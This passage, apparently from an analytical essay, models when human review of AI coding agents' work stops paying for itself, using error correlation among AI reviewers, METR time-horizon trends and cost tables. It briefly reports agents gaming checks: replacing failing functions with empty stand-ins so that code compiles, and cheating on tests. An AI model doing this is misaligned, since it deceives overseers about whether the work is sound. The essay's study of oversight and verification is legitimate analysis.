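| Correlation | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
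|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 18.1% | 18.0% |

With one such reviewer, the billing job has a 27% chance of a sound result, given a 5-hour half-life and a check every 3 hours. Three independent reviewers would raise that to 95%. With a correlation of 0.5 between reviewers, three would raise it only to 50%, and ten to 51%.

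Real models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models acting as judges reached 89.61% accuracy, a gain of 0.06% over the best judge alone. Debate among the judges never beat the strongest judge alone, because a confident wrong verdict could lead a judge that had been right to switch its verdict.

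For votes, a formula in *Hidden Clones* (2026) gives the number of independent voters to which *n* correlated ones are equivalent, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

If votes have a correlation of 0.5, 15 of them are equivalent to fewer than two independent votes, and adding more can never raise that above two. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate for unlimited voters when a hidden common cause affects them all. If each voter is wrong 10% of the time and the hidden correlation is 0.5, the majority is still wrong about 3.5% of the time (calculated from that model). For a 95% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle, the answer chosen by voting can be wrong on only about one step in 20 million. Meyerson and colleagues could reach that level because errors on most moves were close to independent.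 When they ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, it never got the same move wrong both times.

Reviewers from different companies may share fewer mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models make mistakes on largely different moves, which suggests that a mixed panel would do better on their puzzle. But a different kind of check may help more than a different model. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 agents, including some told to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a false claim that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a security flaw. A single practical test refuted it.

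### What a test leaves out

A test can only compare results with what somebody wrote down. When Sumner's agents had to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepted. He had the reviewers reject such workarounds, and the agents stopped using them within hours. METR's agents cheated on tests in similar ways, and Chen and colleagues note in their survey that a substantial share of the reported successes on SWE-bench reflects weak tests or answers that had leaked into the training data.

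Tests are least useful when the agent that did the work also wrote them, because they can contain the same mistake. Bun's tests were better evidence because people had developed them for the old version. The shop could get similar evidence by running last year's orders through both billing systems and comparing the invoices, which would immediately reveal a confusion of cents with dollars.

But someone has to build that comparison. Replacing the engineer's checks with $1 checks saves $988 on the job, which pays for about six and a half hours of her time. If the comparison takes longer than that to build, the shop gains only if the comparison catches errors she would have missed or can be reused. A firm that moves a hundred shops to the same billing system could spread the cost over all of them.

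A proof checker covers every possible case, not just a sample, but it has a similar limit. It can confirm that a program computes a discount exactly as the formal rule states, but someone still has to notice if the rule gives the discount to the wrong customers. For much other work, such as writing a letter to an angry customer or choosing which features to build, no one can write down the right answer in advance. A program can check the letter's spelling and the customer's name, but whether the letter will calm the customer is a matter of judgment.

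### Which work stops needing human checks first

Human checks should disappear first where an independent answer already exists and a mistake does no harm before the automatic check runs. Translating a program into another language, converting records to a new format, and making code faster without changing its results all meet both conditions. So does formal mathematics, once people agree on the statement to prove. Human checks on long runs of small, uniform decisions may go next, if tests on a sample show that repeated attempts rarely make the same mistake.

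New features will probably take longer, because there is no correct old version to compare them with. The engineer might review the agent's tests instead of its code, but this saves effort only if the tests are shorter or easier to judge. She can't take this shortcut when the work depends on taste or on what a customer really meant.

In the billing plan from earlier, moving the records and rewriting the programs take 26 of the 40 hours, and the old system can supply the right answers for most of that work. The engineer would still have to decide which of the old system's oddities are mistakes the new one should not copy, and approve the switch to live customers.

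## How fast the need for human checks is falling

Programs can take over some of the engineer's checks. Others will stop being worth her time because agents will make fewer mistakes. The published trends don't show directly when that will happen, because they cover only success rates of 50% and 80%.

### The lag between 50% and 99% reliability

The three curves described earlier can convert an agent's horizon at one level of reliability into its horizon at another. If an agent's curve keeps its shape as the agent improves, all its horizons grow at the same rate, so the 99% horizon reaches a given length a fixed number of doublings after the 50% horizon did. The table gives that number, calculated from the formulas, for several levels of reliability.

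| Reliability | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 doublings | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 6.1 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 11.5 | 15.7 |

If horizons double every four months, agents reach 99% reliability 2.0, 2.6 or 3.4 years after they reach 50%, depending on the curve. If horizons double every seven months, the gap is 3.6, 4.5 or 5.9 years.

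Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the best agents would have had an even chance of completing 40-hour tasks by about September 2026, but would not reach 99% until between September 2028 and early 2030. If it doubles every seven months, the best agents would reach 99% between mid-2030 and the end of 2032. These dates are for tasks like METR's, which are tidier than the billing job.

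Errors in the measured horizons matter less than the choice of curve. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with an allowance for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of growth at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart suggests.

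### Whether the curve keeps its shape

Some evidence suggests that horizons at higher success rates are growing about as fast as the 50% horizon. As Ord noted, the Weibull shape has changed little as models improved. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates, and expects the same at higher rates that it can't measure. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview 14 months later, the 50% horizon grew about 17-fold and the 80% horizon about 12-fold, although METR used different sets of tasks for the two models.

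Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post about the faster trend, pointed out that the 80% horizon seemed to return to its older, slower growth after o3, while the 50% horizon kept accelerating. One suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like shape, because its 50% horizon was very long but its 80% horizon was only average. He was puzzled when the fitted shape turned out to be much like that of other agents.

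OpenAI's data on its own researchers' tasks casts more doubt on the assumption. A log-logistic curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month puts the 50% horizon at about 55 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 17, because the curve became flatter. Extended to 99%, the curves imply that the horizon got shorter. That is hard to believe, and two points per curve establish little about the extremes. But the slow growth at 80% agrees with what Naam found. Impossible requests could explain this slow growth, as discussed earlier.

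The Weibull curve also gives strange results at the extremes. The curve fitted to METR's human testers implies that people are 99% reliable only on tasks that take less than a tenth of a second. Either the curve is wrong for very short tasks, or many of the testers' failures had little to do with task length. The lag of ten doublings is therefore probably best treated as a pessimistic case.

### Checkpoints further apart

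The shop can check less often even before it gets 99% reliability. Under the square-root rule, the best checkpoint interval grows with the square root of the half-life. If the half-life doubles every four months, the interval doubles about every eight.

The next table starts from a half-life of 3.5 hours, in the middle of the range implied by OpenAI's October figures, and assumes it doubles every four months. Prices and review times are the same as before. A quick check takes 15 minutes, and reading everything adds a fifth of the work's length.

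| Date | Half-life | Best interval, quick checks | Her time on the 40-hour job, quick checks | Her time, reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 3.5 h | 2.4 h | 6.7 h | 19.5 h |
| October 2027 | 28 h | 8.3 h | 1.5 h | 11.3 h |
| October 2028 | 224 h | 25 h | 26 min | 9.1 h |
| October 2029 | 1,792 h | one check at the end | 15 min | 8.4 h |

With a seven-month doubling time, the half-life would be only 38 hours in October 2028 and the best interval just under 10 hours.

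The engineer's work nearly disappears within two years when checking only requires comparing totals. When she has to read the code, her time falls by half, to about 8 hours, and better agents reduce it further only if the shop decides to stop reading some of the code.

She may also have more jobs to check. At the four-month rate, the number of quick checks per hour of work falls by a factor of about three each year, so a firm still needs more checks in total if its agents' workload grows faster than that, which is possible. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. At $17.60 an hour, that would buy about 1,300 hours of human-equivalent work. Checking it every 2.4 hours would take 137 hours of review a day, and even checking every 25 hours would take 13. The real review time is probably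 lower, because the newest models may cost far more per hour and some of the money may go on parallel attempts that nobody needs to read. Even so, nobody working at that scale can be checking as often as the formula recommends.

### An older forecast with newer numbers

Stakenborg also used the cost model described earlier to forecast when agents could carry out a month-long plan (160 hours of human work). The forecast started from a 50% horizon of 5 hours in February 2026 and assumed that the horizon doubles every seven months, with a Weibull shape of 0.7. Under these assumptions, agents would have a 50% chance of completing such a plan in January 2029.

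The table repeats the calculation with the same shape but newer starting points, the 17.4-hour horizon from April 2026 and the 2.4 hours inferred from OpenAI's own work in October.

| Chance of success | Original forecast | METR's tasks, 4-month doubling | METR's tasks, 7-month doubling | OpenAI's work, 4-month doubling | OpenAI's work, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Jul 2027 | Jul 2026 | Sep 2026 | Dec 2027 | Nov 2028 |
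| 25% | Mar 2028 | Nov 2026 | Apr 2027 | May 2028 | Jul 2029 |
| 50% | Jan 2029 | May 2027 | Feb 2028 | Oct 2028 | May 2030 |

On METR's tasks, the even chance comes 11 to 20 months earlier than Stakenborg forecast. On OpenAI's work, it comes three months earlier or 16 months later, depending on how fast horizons double. At either growth rate, the choice of starting tasks changes the date more than the doubling rate does.

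Even at the earliest date, human checks would be far from obsolete. An agent that completes a month's work only half the time would still need about $2,800 in computing for each attempt, at Stakenborg's prices. On this curve, it would also fail at more than a fifth of 40-hour jobs.

### Why horizons have grown exponentially

All these dates assume that exponential growth continues. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. But a good fit doesn't explain the growth or show how long it will last.

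The compounding formula partly explains this trend. If the horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, it grows exponentially whenever developers cut the error rate by the same proportion every few months. Karpathy's march of nines follows this pattern. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the error rate, and each took his team at Tesla 20 to 30 months. For AI agents, a tenfold cut equals 3.3 doublings of the horizon, which take 23 months at the seven-month rate and 13 months at the four-month rate. So AI agents have improved over the long run at about the pace he remembers from self-driving cars, and recently at nearly twice that pace.

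It is less clear why the error rate should fall so steadily. One possibility is that the time a task takes a person is a proxy for the number of different skills it requires. The hazard rate then reflects the share of those skills that agents still lack. Errors in machine learning often fall as a power of the amount of training data. For example, each tenfold increase in data might halve them. If companies increase the relevant data and practice exponentially, the share of missing skills shrinks exponentially and horizons grow exponentially.

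If this explanation is right, growth should slow when companies can no longer increase agents' practice as quickly. Practice in one kind of work should also help little with very different kinds. For example, an agent that has written millions of test programs may not have learned how an annoyed wholesale customer will react to a new invoice.

*METR Time Horizons* gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. The post attributes much of the speed-up since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which at first used a small share of computing and so could expand very fast. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as total computing. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. It also cites Ord's argument that the recent gains came mainly from letting models compute for longer on each task. If he is right, progress should also return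 to its earlier rate soon.

METR's data did not show the slowdown by spring 2026. From Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 to 17.4 hours, doubling every 2.7 months, though both horizon estimates are very uncertain.

### What forecasters expect

AI 2027, the most aggressive of the well-known forecasts, has already missed, at least for real work. Naam writes that, on a scale of software tasks like METR's, agents in this 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project would be doing tasks of several months by late 2026 and of more than a year by the end of 2027. The group has since revised its forecasts. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is far below the scenario's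 figures but far above the minutes that Naam calculates for 80% reliability inside OpenAI and Google.

*METR Time Horizons* calculates that if the recent pace lasted through 2027, models would have horizons of about six months of work in early 2028, but its best guess is that the pace won't last.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It had just declared that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system is also meant to work under human supervision, so if OpenAI meets its target, it will have a much better agent that people still supervise.

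### What could keep people checking for longer

Agents are improving fastest where a program can mark their work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. Newsroom America gives the usual reason, that developers find reinforcement learning hard to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Work that no program can mark is also the work that most needs a human check, so the average trend in horizons probably overstates how quickly the engineer's remaining checks will become unnecessary.

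Firms may also respond to better agents by giving them bigger jobs. OpenAI says its researchers are already handing agents more complex tasks. Suppose the shop's agent improves from a 20-hour half-life to an 80-hour one, and the shop moves from 40-hour jobs to 160-hour jobs. The chance that an unchecked run succeeds stays at 25%. The best interval between quick checks only about doubles, from 6.8 hours to 14.7, while the jobs are four times as long, so each job needs about twice as many checks. The number of checks per hour of work still falls, but the firm would not see agents finish their jobs unsupervised more often.

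A third obstacle is the time it takes to learn that an agent has become reliable. To be 95% confident that fewer than one job in a hundred fails, a firm needs about 300 successes in a row, which takes a year at 25 jobs a month. By then, horizons would have doubled three times at the faster rate, and the firm would probably have replaced the agent it had tested. Pooling results across firms would help, and so would evidence from earlier models if newer ones fail in similar ways. As errors become rarer, the engineer also gets less practice at finding them and has less reason to look hard for them.

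### What could make checks unnecessary sooner

As the previous section explained, cheap automatic checks could replace the engineer in some work long before agents reach 99% reliability without help. Agents could also start to learn as they work. An agent might remember from an earlier job that wholesale customers pay in arrears, which a new contractor would have to be told.

Stakenborg argues that the shape of the curve will stay near 0.7 until models can learn during a task, and that such learning would matter more for very long plans than cheaper computing. With a 17.4-hour horizon, an agent succeeds at about 4% of month-long jobs if its shape is 0.7, and about 21% if it is 0.37, the human value. A lower shape would also strengthen the case for checking early and then less often.

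AI could also speed up the research that improves AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation by METR, published on 5 November 2026. Scores on Anthropic's internal index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind this estimate from the public version. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

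Anthropic's index is not a time horizon, and METR's finding applies to tasks that are easy to measure. The four-month doubling time already includes some of the acceleration. Even if horizons doubled every two months, 99% reliability would come at least a year after 50% reliability. The people in METR's investigation also remained in charge. The Indian Express reports that much of the speed-up came from researchers using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. The best evidence so far that AI speeds up its own development therefore comes from supervised work.

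### Which human checks last longest

A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* suggested that users need a higher success rate when they can't easily tell whether the work succeeded and when failure would be damaging. Software is fairly easy to test, and backups limit the damage from failure, whereas the results of military operations are hard to assess and failures can do great harm. Price also matters, because a firm will keep paying for a cheap check long after it has dropped an expensive one.

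The last table combines these for a 40-hour job. A short check takes 15 minutes, and a long one takes 8 hours more. A failure does $7,500 of damage if the firm can fix it and $100,000 if it can't. The third column gives the half-life at which checking stops being worth its cost, assuming a constant hazard and a reviewer who catches every error. The dates assume the half-life is 3.5 hours in October 2026 and doubles every four or seven months.

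| Kind of work | Example | Half-life needed | Human checks stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly to check, reversible | A new feature that the shop can switch off | 130 h | mid-2028 to late 2029 |
| Costly to check, irreversible | New code that handles customers' card numbers | 2,200 h | late 2029 to early 2032 |
| Cheap to check, reversible | Converted records, compared with old invoices | 5,000 h | spring 2030 to late 2032 |
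| Cheap to check, irreversible | Deleting live data or emailing every customer | 73,000 h | mid-2031 to early 2035 |

The dates are rough, and those for irreversible work are probably too early. Having a human approve a deletion stops being worthwhile only when the agent succeeds at about 99.96% of such jobs. If success follows a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, the agent would reach that level more than two years later, even at the faster rate.

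People will probably stop checking converted records well before 2030, because a program can compare the invoices for them. The engineer's approval before a deletion could last longest, since it costs almost nothing and can prevent a large loss. Code that handles card numbers is the most troubling case, because proper review costs more than $1,200 per job and usually finds nothing once agents are good. A firm in a hurry therefore has a strong incentive to drop the review years too soon.
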